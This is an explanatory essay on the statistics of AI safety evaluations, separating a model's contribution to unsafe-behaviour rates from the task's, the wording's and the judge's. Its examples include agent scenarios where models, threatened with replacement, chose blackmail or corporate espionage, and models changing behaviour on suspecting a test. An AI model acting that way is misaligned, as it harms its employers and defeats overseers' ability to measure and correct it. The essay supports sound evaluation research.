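# Separating what a model contributes to an evaluation score from what the task contributes

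## What an evaluation score is made of

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of questions or scenarios and reports the share of responses it labels unsafe. The questions and scenarios range from direct requests for help with a crime to long simulations in which the model works as an agent, with tools and a task, and has the chance to act against its employer. Developers cite the resulting scores when they release a model, and auditors use them when they advise on deployment. A good deal of any score comes from the test, although people often treat scores as properties of the model, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

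Most of the tools for separating a model's contribution to a score from the task's come from two older fields, psychometrics and causal inference. Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests, provides ways to distinguish a strong pupil from an easy exam. Causal inference provides ways to work out what would have happened if one condition had been different. An average alone does neither. In *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook on AI evaluation, Truong and Koyejo (2026) call a system's average accuracy largely uninformative about why it succeeds or where it fails. For safety tests, the practical question is when a high rate of unsafe behaviour reveals something about this model, and when any comparable model would have behaved the same way.

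### How a response becomes a score

An evaluation score starts with an item, which is one question, prompt or scenario that the evaluator gives to a model and scores. Someone has to choose the item's wording and format, and that choice affects the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points safer when they answered freely than when they picked from a list. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the wording.

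Chance affects a score because a language model usually draws each piece of its response at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 runs. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so an evaluator who ran it once could have recorded any of the three. The percentages may not carry over to the largest systems.

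Then a judge, usually another language model with a written rubric, labels the response. Its verdict can affect the score more than any earlier step. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected one response from each of 13 open models to each prompt in five safety benchmarks, then ran all five benchmarks' scorers on every response. For prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97 per cent of responses unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked 12 per cent of the same responses unsafe. Much of the gap comes from different definitions, since the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts any answer at all as unsafe and the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful detail. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also take the 97 per cent as a warning about old judges that can no longer distinguish current models from one another.

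A published rate depends on at least five things: the model, the items, the wording, the sampling runs and the judge. Measuring the effects of the wording, the sampling runs and the judge requires data in which evaluators vary each one separately. Separating the effects of the model and the items takes less data, and a small table is enough to show them.

### The response matrix

When several models face the same items, their scores form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, treats every AI evaluation as producing such a table. A cell can hold a single verdict, 0 or 1, or a rate over repeated runs, and it stays empty if nobody ran that model on that item. In agent evaluations, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its steps.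 The scores in that row therefore reflect the scaffold's contribution as well as the model's.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) builds a large matrix of this kind from up to 192 models and 5,255 items drawn from eight safety benchmarks. Only 169 models had complete responses on all eight. The researchers dropped 188 items that had gone unanswered or had produced the same verdict for every model. An item that every model fails may describe an alarming situation, but it doesn't help distinguish one model from another.

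The matrix below is fictional and small enough to work by hand. Each cell gives the percentage of runs in which the model behaved unsafely. Item 1 is a direct harmful request, and item 2 is the same request framed as fiction. Item 3 is an agent scenario in which the model's goal conflicts with what its employer now wants. Item 4 is the same scenario with an added threat to replace the AI.

| Model | Item 1: direct request | Item 2: fiction | Item 3: goal conflict | Item 4: conflict and threat | Model average |
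|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Item average | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 25 |

Suppose for now that each rate is exact, as if it came from thousands of runs with one wording and one judge.

### Splitting one cell

The cell that would make the news is D's 90 on item 4. The average of all sixteen cells is 25. D's own average is 40, which is 15 above that, and this difference is D's model component: how far the model's score lies above or below the average of the comparison models across the same items. Item 4 averages 50 over the four models, 25 above the overall average, and that is its item component. If nothing else were going on, D's rate on item 4 would be 25 + 15 + 25 = 65. The actual rate is 90. The 25 points left over are the interaction, the part of a model's score on an item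 that remains after the overall average and the two components come out:

90 = 25 (overall average) + 15 (model D) + 25 (item 4) + 25 (interaction)

The same subtraction for every cell gives these interactions:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| C | +10 | +10 | −5 | −15 |
| D | −10 | −10 | −5 | +25 |

Interaction means that a model does better or worse on a particular item than its general level and the item's general difficulty predict. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a model that has memorised one question. Gringras found an interaction between models and scaffolds in real data. One scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, hands the parts to separate model calls and merges the answers. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered the measured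 safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The two changes average to a rise of one point, which is far from the effect on either model.

The split is arithmetic and easy to overinterpret. Interactions must add up to zero along every row and column, so one extreme cell shifts the other interactions in its row and column. D's interactions of −10 on items 1 and 2 do not show that D is unusually safe on harmful requests, because B has the same rates on those items. The two models also agree on item 3, so the 10-point gap between their model components (15 for D, 5 for B) comes entirely from their 40-point difference on item 4, averaged over four items. Even D's "general" component therefore partly reflects one scenario. It also depends on the other models in the reference pool, A, B and C, and would change if they were replaced.

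Chance can also look like interaction. Suppose the evaluator had run item 4 only ten times and D had behaved unsafely in nine of them. A model with a true rate of 65 per cent and no interaction would produce nine or more unsafe runs out of ten about 9 per cent of the time. A judge that misreads D's style on this one scenario would produce the same pattern. Repeated runs reduce the error from chance but not the error from the judge.

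### Three stories about the same 90 per cent

Readers could reasonably draw three different conclusions from a headline such as "Model D takes the unsafe action in 90 per cent of runs".

One reading is that the scenario itself causes the unsafe behavior. Every model in the pool, including C, the safest, has its highest unsafe rate on item 4. On this reading, a different model in D's place would also do badly, and the result is mostly a warning about putting agents into such situations, or a sign that the scenario leaves them no acceptable option.

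Another possible explanation is that D is less safe in general, which is consistent with its average being the highest of the four models. If so, D should also do worse than the other three on unrelated tests, and the remedy is to change its training or not deploy it.

The remaining possibility is that D has a specific reaction to the threat. Moving from item 3 to item 4 raises the unsafe rate by 10 points each for A, B and C, and by 50 for D. If so, we would expect D to be unusually unsafe in other scenarios that threaten to replace it, but to behave ordinarily elsewhere.

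This matrix gives little evidence that D is generally unsafe, because D matches B on every item except item 4. The scenario clearly accounts for part of the rate, and D's reaction to what changed between items 3 and 4 accounts for most of the rest. The headline number alone would have been consistent with any of these three explanations.

Researchers face the same ambiguity with real scenarios. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulations much like items 3 and 4, and found that models sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. The study's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), cites the consistency across providers as evidence that the behaviour is not specific to one company's approach. That inference is sound, but it doesn't explain why the models behave alike. A high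 rate across the whole pool is a large item component, which could mean either that all current models share a disposition they would show in many settings, or that the scenario is so constrained that almost any capable model would act the same way. Changing the scenario might help decide between these explanations, but adding another model would not.

### The causal vocabulary

The claim that the threat made D behave unsafely is causal, and causal claims have a standard vocabulary. An intervention is an action that sets a condition to a chosen value, such as the evaluator adding the threat to the scenario. A potential outcome is the result that would occur under a given setting of that condition. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies, but would have lived without it. The effect of the transplant on Zeus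 is the difference between these two potential outcomes. In real life, a doctor sees only one of them.

Unlike Zeus, a language model can be run again with the other prompt. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) defends this simple procedure even for models that answer at random, because the answers a model might have given to a different prompt are the answers it gives when someone runs that prompt. Other researchers prefer to hold the random draws fixed between the two runs, which matters for questions about a single response but not for a difference between rates. D's potential outcomes are a rate of 40 per cent without the threat and 90 per cent with it, so the threat's effect is 50 percentage points.

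It is less certain which part of the edit had that effect. A sentence about replacing the AI adds new words and extra length along with the threat. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes every such edit as a compound treatment, which combines the feature of interest with the language that expresses it. The 50 points are the effect of this particular edit, and an evaluator would need to try other wordings to attribute them to the threat itself.

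A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Hernán and Robins describe an investigator who wonders whether one pedestrian looking up makes others look up, when a clap of thunder may have made them all do it. Evaluators face the same problem when they compare scenarios from different sources. If one team wrote most of the scenarios with threats and also tended to leave the model no safe option, scenarios with threats would show higher unsafe rates even if threats had no effect on any model. Items 3 and 4 avoid this problem because they are the same scenario before and after one edit.

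A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of hospital care that affects deaths partly through complications of therapy. In D's case, the threat might make the scenario look staged, and the model might change its behaviour because it recognises a test. That recognition, called evaluation awareness, would then be a mediator. Unlike adjusting for a confounder, which removes a bias, adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study.

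### Log-odds

Adding components in percentage points can give an impossible rate. For model C on item 1, the sum is 25 − 15 − 20 = −10 per cent. Most of the statistical models for response matrices therefore work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. For D on item 4, the odds are 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A rate of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and lower rates have negative values. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so sums of components always convert back into possible rates. The textbook's basic formula has the same shape as the split above, with a model term, an item term and an interaction that together give the log-odds of a response. A rate of exactly zero, such as A's on item 1, has no finite log-odds, which is one reason analysts fit these models to the counts of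 safe and unsafe runs instead of converting each cell.

The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. The threat affects A and C equally in percentage points, raising each by 10, but not in log-odds, where A rises by 0.44 (from 30 to 40 per cent) and C by 0.81 (from 10 to 20 per cent). D rises by 2.6 in log-odds, and its rise stands out on either scale.

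## Choosing the comparison that answers the question

The threat in item 4 raised model D's unsafe rate by 50 points, but an evaluator could report other numbers about D. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate an estimand. Four estimands cover most of what people want from a safety evaluation, and the fictional matrix gives values for three of them.

| Question | Estimand | Value for model D |
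|---|---|---|
| Is D less safe than the model we use now? | D's rate minus the rate of a named baseline on the same items | Against B: 10 points over all four items, 40 points on item 4 |
| Does the threat make D behave worse? | D's rate with the threat minus its rate without it | 90 − 40 = 50 points |
| Does the threat affect D more than it affects other models? | The effect on D minus the average effect on A, B and C | 50 − 10 = 40 points |
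| Does the threat work by making D suspect a test? | The part of the 50 points that runs through D's suspicion | Unknown without further data |

A company about to replace B with D mostly needs to know how D compares with B, whatever explains the difference. Evaluators have to name the baseline, because D's excess on item 4 is 40 points over B and 70 over C. The effect of the threat on D matters to someone who can prevent D from encountering such threats, but it doesn't show that D is unusual. If the threat had also raised the scores of A, B and C by 50 points, the effect on D would still be 50 points, but it would be no larger than the effect on the other models, and the result would be a warning about the scenario. The part of the effect that comes from D suspecting a test bears on whether the behaviour would appear outside tests, but measuring that part requires separate methods.

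### What a complete matrix identifies

Records of ordinary use would not supply the comparison between D and B, because people choose which model to use. If users take their riskiest tasks to D, its records will contain more unsafe behaviour even if the two models are equally safe. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with this problem by defining a model's value as the average outcome if the whole target population were assigned that model. It also defines a model's value in a given context, which corresponds to asking about item 4 alone.

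When an evaluator gives every item to every model, she carries out that intervention for the items in the test. Since all the models answer the same items, a gap between two models' scores cannot come from differences in the items they faced, and a gap between two items' scores cannot come from differences in which models answered them. If she runs each item enough times and keeps the wording and judge fixed, she knows how each model behaves on each item.

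She still doesn't know why an item is hard. Item 4 averages 45 points more than item 1, but item 1 is a direct request, while item 4 is an agent scenario with a job to do, a goal conflict and a threat. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Only items 3 and 4 differ by a single edit.

She also doesn't know which property of a model is responsible. Replacing B with D may change the developer, the training data, the size and the safety training all at once. Sorting models by one property doesn't solve this, and *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) explains why. In its setup, a random process generates a training corpus, a language model learns from the corpus, and the researchers score the model against the original process. If they select corpora that have some property, they also select the processes that tend to produce such corpora, so a difference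 in performance may be due to the process. Imposing the property on the corpora breaks the link between the property and the process. An evaluator who compares models with and without a certain kind of safety training has the same problem as researchers who select corpora, because the developers who use that training probably differ in other ways too.

*LeakScale* (2026) trains a property into real models to estimate how much a score rises when a model has seen benchmark material in training. It uses two adapters, small sets of extra weights for a base model, each trained on a different half of the groups of related test items. For every group, one adapter has seen the relevant material and the other has not. The difference between their scores estimates the effect of exposure, and the base model's accuracy cancels out. A safety evaluator could do the same with, say, training documents about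 AI systems being replaced. Fine-tuning at least changes one thing on purpose, though it may not reproduce the way a disposition arises in ordinary training.

### Which models count as "any model"

Any claim about what another model would have done needs a reference pool, the set of models that stands in for "any model". Including D in its own pool lowers its excess on item 4 from 53.3 points to 40, because the pool's average rises from 36.7 per cent to 50. In a pool of *n* models that includes the target, the target's excess is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of its excess over the others, or three quarters here. The difference hardly matters in a pool of 100, but with four models it is better to leave the target out.

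The choice of the other models matters more. Suppose the pool were three models that D's developer had fine-tuned from D, with rates of 85, 90 and 95 per cent on item 4. D's excess would be zero, and the scenario would look like one in which any model misbehaves.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found this pattern in real data. They took 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard and fitted an item response model, which predicts each answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They then looked for agreement between models beyond what ability and difficulty could explain. They found almost none in a pool of only OpenAI models, because the fit had assigned very high difficulty to the questions these models tended to miss together. As the researchers added models from other developers, the estimated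 difficulties became less extreme and the OpenAI models began to look correlated. The same thing happened with small income classifiers they had trained. Forty random forests appeared unrelated to one another until the researchers added other types of classifier to the pool.

Difficulty is always relative to some set of models. Someone choosing between four products can reasonably use those four as the pool. A developer who suspects that a new training method caused D's behaviour would do better to compare D with its predecessor and any sibling trained without the method. The claim that a scenario leaves no acceptable option is much broader, so it calls for models that differ as much as possible. Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to use what they know about developers and architectures to choose a pool, and to justify the choice.

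### How many independent models the pool contains

A varied pool is hard to assemble, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An evaluator who went by company names would have counted them as two separate models. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two, but a common base model could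 produce that kind of agreement, as could distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Mixing model families helps a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. I would discount those figures somewhat, if only because each error is a forecast minus the same yes-or-no outcome, which can itself make the errors correlate.

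 Three models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any training data.

A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of models. If a pool has *k* models and the average correlation between pairs is *r*, the effective size is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the errors of nine language models from seven families with what independent errors would produce. The models judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such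 item.

The formula also applies to a reference pool, but Kohli's number may not, since judging sentences is very different from misbehaving in an agent scenario. At a correlation of 0.26, a pool of 16 models would count as 3.3 independent models, and doubling the pool to 32 would raise that only to 3.5. Evaluators would need to estimate the correlation on their own safety items, after removing the differences in difficulty that they want the pool to measure.

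How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about how the models now on the market behave in item 4, their shared habits are part of the answer, and each of the 16 misbehaving models counts separately. But 16 related models may provide only as much evidence as three or four unrelated ones that the scenario would push any competent agent into misbehaving, including one with a very different training history. The consistency that Anthropic found across 16 models in its blackmail and espionage simulations is therefore better evidence about current models than about the scenarios.

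### Interactions that depend on the scale

The comparison between D and the pool also depends on how the evaluator measures a change. These are the changes from item 3 to item 4 on three scales:

| Model | Unsafe rate | Change in points | Rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 → 40 | +10 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| B | 40 → 50 | +10 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| C | 10 → 20 | +10 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
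| D | 40 → 90 | +50 | 2.25 | 13.5 |

A, B and C each rose by 10 points, but their odds rose by different amounts, as did their log-odds. If we compare rates by division, C, whose rate doubled, even appears to have reacted almost as strongly as D.

Some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the rates in order. D and B both start at 40 per cent and D ends higher, so D's rise is larger than B's on any such scale. Effects in opposite directions also stay opposite. In Gringras's experiment, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 look less safe and Llama 4 look safer, and it would still do so in log-odds. The comparison between D and C may depend on the scale, because the two models start from different rates and both get worse.

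Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many extra unsafe runs a threat would cause. Log-odds are usually better for predicting rates near 0 or 100 per cent. An evaluator who reports an interaction should name the scale and tell readers if the interaction disappears on another reasonable scale.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Choosing a scale involves a view of how models and items combine to produce a response. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. Reporting an average usually means assuming classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error and every item counts equally. Item response theory instead combines ability and difficulty additively on the log-odds scale. Other theories divide ability into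 separate skills.

To show that the choice matters, one study applied four theories of which skills tasks require to seven open models on eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Skill estimates also depended on the theory. Under a theory without a world-knowledge skill, poor film recommendations could only be counted as weak social reasoning. When the theory included that skill, some of the failures were attributed to missing knowledge, and the estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

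Evaluators could disagree in the same way about the fictional matrix. Averaging all four items, which gives D 40 per cent and B 30, assumes that they are all evidence about one thing called safety. An evaluator who thinks that refusing harmful requests and obeying an employer are separate dispositions would report two numbers for each model. D and B would tie at 15 per cent on the requests, and D would score 65 per cent to B's 45 on the agent scenarios.

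One reply is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a quick average is good enough if it tracks what developers care about. Jo and Wilson accept this use but point out that it still relies on assumptions about which variation is noise, and that people often reuse scores for other purposes. The point about reuse seems right for safety tests, where a score a developer collected to catch regressions can end up being used to support a public claim. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

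A theory can be explicit and still be wrong about what the test measures. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for a test to be valid for measuring an attribute. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the AI measurement textbook, gives the example of a coding benchmark with very stable scores whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The top models had trained on that site, so the benchmark measures memorisation. Item 4 measures willingness to defy an employer only if models have such a disposition and differences in it cause the differences in their rates. If D's 53-point excess came from misunderstanding one of its tools, it would be just as large but would measure something else.

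Many validity theorists instead treat validity as a property of how people interpret a score, and ask how well the evidence supports that interpretation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the two accounts as complementary, because one concerns what must be true and the other concerns how to argue for it.

The causal account is hard to apply in practice because several causal structures can fit the same scores, so a good fit cannot establish that the attribute exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were test answers, fit the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, perfectly. Nobody would conclude that the people who tossed the coins differed in coin-tossing ability. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two theories that can imply identical correlations between items,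 one with two related abilities and the other with a general ability plus two specific ones. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pattern of joint successes and failures in a set of models, there are hidden variables that make the models' responses independent once those variables are known.

This limits what a response matrix can show about a single model, but it doesn't refute the two conditions, which define validity without providing an easy way to check it. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a trait inferred from differences between people explains those differences but doesn't by itself explain why one person gave a particular answer. Einstein may have outscored John because he was more intelligent, but that doesn't mean the same variable describes a process inside Einstein's head. By the same argument, a low position on a safety scale fitted to many models would not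 explain what happened inside D when it read the threat.

Unlike psychologists, evaluators can change the model and test it again. If one general disposition towards safety drives D's responses to all four items, training D to refuse more of the requests in items 1 and 2 should also lower its rate on item 4. If refusal and obedience to an employer are separate, the rate on item 4 should stay near 90 per cent. One such experiment would not be conclusive, because the training might change other things too, but it can help distinguish between two explanations that fit the original matrix equally well.

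## Collecting crossed data and splitting the variance

The fictional matrix gave exact rates under one wording and one judge. Generalizability theory, which psychometricians developed for exams marked by human raters, is the standard way to plan the collection and analysis of scores that also vary with the wording, the judge and chance. It estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more items, judges or runs.

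### Crossing every factor

In a crossed design, every model answers every item in every wording, and every judge scores every response. Ten models, 100 items, three wordings and three runs make 9,000 responses, and three judges make 27,000 verdicts. The judges can all score the same saved responses, so an extra judge costs less than an extra run. If each model had its own judge instead, a strict judge could produce the same scores as an unsafe model, and no later analysis could separate the two effects.

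The wordings have to ask for the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried several wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With four of them, accuracy was between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and wording accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until they were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70 per cent. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the answer format. That seems right, but the decision affects the result far more than anything in the statistical analysis.

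Repeated runs also need checking for cached answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judges to score the same responses three times and at first got byte-identical answers in 99.8 per cent of cases, because the service that relayed the requests was returning stored copies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### Estimating the components

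With models, items, judges and runs, the equation for one score is

*X* = μ + *m* + *i* + *j* + *mi* + *mj* + *ij* + *mij* + *e*

Here μ is the overall average, *m* and *i* are the model and item components, and *mi* is their interaction, as in the fictional matrix. The term *j* is a judge's general severity. A judge who is lenient towards one model's style contributes to *mj*, and one who is strict about a particular item contributes to *ij*. The term *mij* covers a judge's reaction to one model on one item, and *e* is whatever changes from run to run. Wordings also add their own term and further interactions.

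A variance component is the variance of one of these terms. The fictional matrix has only models and items. Its squared interactions add up to 1,400, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 gives an interaction variance of 155.6. The four model averages have a variance of 166.7, but each is an average over four items, so this figure includes a quarter of the interaction variance. Subtracting that quarter leaves 127.8 for models, and the same steps give 344.4 for items. Items therefore account for 55 per cent of the total variance, interaction for 25 per cent and models for 20 per cent.

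With more factors, evaluators usually leave this to software that fits a mixed model, in which every source and interaction has its own variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives the code and works through a simulated example in which three language models mark 120 pieces of student writing. Deleting 3 per cent of the ratings at random hardly changed the estimates. Having only three models was a much bigger problem, because the variance in their severity was estimated at 0.077 with an interval from 0.02 to 4.14. The 20 per cent attributed to models in the fictional matrix is based on four models, so it would be about as uncertain.

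For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models that can work on the log-odds scale, as item response theory does.

### Why one run per cell is not enough

Suppose the evaluator runs each of the sixteen cells once and records 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 otherwise. A cell with a true rate *p* then has a run-to-run variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for D on item 4 and averages 0.1375 over the table. The interaction variance is only 0.0156, so about nine tenths of the variance left after removing the model and item averages would be noise. The evaluator could not tell this from the data, because *mi* and *e* cannot be separated with only one run per cell.

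Running every cell twice separates the interaction from the noise. Both runs of a cell share the same interaction, so any difference between them is noise, and half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance. Two runs per cell are enough to measure the noise over the whole table, but a reliable figure for one cell takes many more. Even with ten runs, the noise in a cell's average is about as large as the typical interaction here.

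Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had to work with this limitation. They added typos, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and other changes that leave a question's meaning intact, and split the variance of each model's answers in two:

variance of answers = variance between items' average scores + average variance within an item

The within-item part made up roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. But each model answered each version only once, so the within-item part also includes run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of wording.

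On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half the variance to wording, compared with Messing's 2.7 per cent. The two figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues included damaged text, while Messing compared clean rewordings. They also split the variance of single answers, while Messing split the variance of the average score, where a question that flips from right to wrong often cancels one that flips the other way. The variance of single answers matters more to an evaluator who cares about one scenario, such as item 4.

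A similar distinction explains why repeating runs can be worthwhile even when repeat effects are small. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models, and separately 10 reasoning strategies on one model, 30 times each on six tasks. Repeat effects, meaning shifts in a whole run's scores, accounted for 0.6 per cent of the variance for models and 1.2 per cent for strategies, while about a quarter (26.7 and 24.8 per cent) remained unexplained. The analysis had already removed each system's average on each item, so the unexplained quarter must consist largely of the same system doing better or worse on the same item from one run to the next. Such variation mostly averages out over a long benchmark but not within a single item, and it persisted at temperature zero.

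### What more items, judges and runs buy

When models share the same items and judges, item difficulty and judge severity cancel out of the comparison. The remaining error comes from the terms that involve the model:

error variance = σ²ₘᵢ/*n*ᵢ + σ²ₘⱼ/*n*ⱼ + σ²ₘᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

where *n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects real differences between models:

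G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + error variance)

It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as good enough. More runs shrink only the last error term. More items shrink every error term except σ²ₘⱼ, the disagreement between judges about which models are better. More judges shrink every error term except σ²ₘᵢ.

In Anand's data, nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. The variance was 0.044 between systems, 0.286 for the interaction of system and item, and 0.267 for the three-way interaction of system, item and judge. Anand's other results imply about 0.029 for the interaction of system and judge and about 0.10 for repeat verdicts. The table starts with 30 items, one judge and one run, then shows three ways to use ten times as many verdicts.

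| Design | System–item error | System–judge error | Three-way error | Run error | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 0.0095 | 0.0293 | 0.0089 | 0.0033 | 0.46 |
| 30 items, 1 judge, 10 runs | 0.0095 | 0.0293 | 0.0089 | 0.0003 | 0.48 |
| 300 items, 1 judge, 1 run | 0.0010 | 0.0293 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.58 |
| 30 items, 10 judges, 1 run | 0.0095 | 0.0029 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.76 |

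With one judge, G cannot exceed 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029), or about 0.60, however many items are used. Ten judges give a higher G with only 30 items. The same error variance determines the smallest difference between two systems that the test can detect, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), which is 0.63 points in the first row and 0.32 in the last. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were smaller than 0.63.

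Each run in this table judges an existing response again. Except for one special set of questions, each system answered each item only once, so random variation in its answers is counted as part of the system–item interaction. A safety evaluator would want to collect new responses too. The ceiling also depends on the judges. It rises from 0.60 to 0.80 if the panel contains only the six current-generation judges, and to nearly 1 on a smaller set of items if judges choose the better of two responses instead of awarding points. Choosing between responses introduces an order bias, though, as the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

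Judges also affect scores in safety tests. Messing took 141 responses by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judges classify each one. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent and took nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight runs, took 120 times as many and cut the standard error by only another 5 per cent. An evaluator who ignored the judges and wordings would have reported a standard error less than half the right size in Messing's safety and political applications. More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around one judge's opinion. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena,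 where people vote for the better of two answers, a nominal 95 per cent interval based on one judge and one wording contained the panel's average only 78 per cent of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

Messing's safety analysis treats each response as an item, so it has no separate term for the model under test and can't show whether judges contribute more variance than models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares how much the model under test, the auditor model and the judge each contribute to variance in safety scores. The model under test contributed the most, even when the researchers looked only at safety-trained models or only at models whose refusals they had removed. But the models differed a good deal in size, and a pool of closely matched models might give a different order.

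Where a computer checks the answers, the choice is simply between more items and more runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems in two wordings, with five runs of each. For *N* problems and *R* runs, the variance of one model's score is

(σ²_b + μ_w/*R*) / *N*

where σ²_b is the variance between problems in the model's success rate and μ_w is the average run-to-run variance. The intraclass correlation, σ²_b / (σ²_b + μ_w), measures how alike repeated runs of the same problem are. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and for about 80 per cent of problems all five runs gave the same result. For the median model, unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by only 14 per cent. Running 100 problems for ever would give the same precision as running 134 problems once.

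If a new problem costs *c* times as much as a run, the formula of Zhou and colleagues puts the best number of runs per problem at roughly 0.53√*c* for their data, or about five when *c* is 100. Realistic agent scenarios favour more repetition than a programming test does, because they take a long time to write and models often behave unsafely in some runs and safely in others. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which also made their runs more alike.

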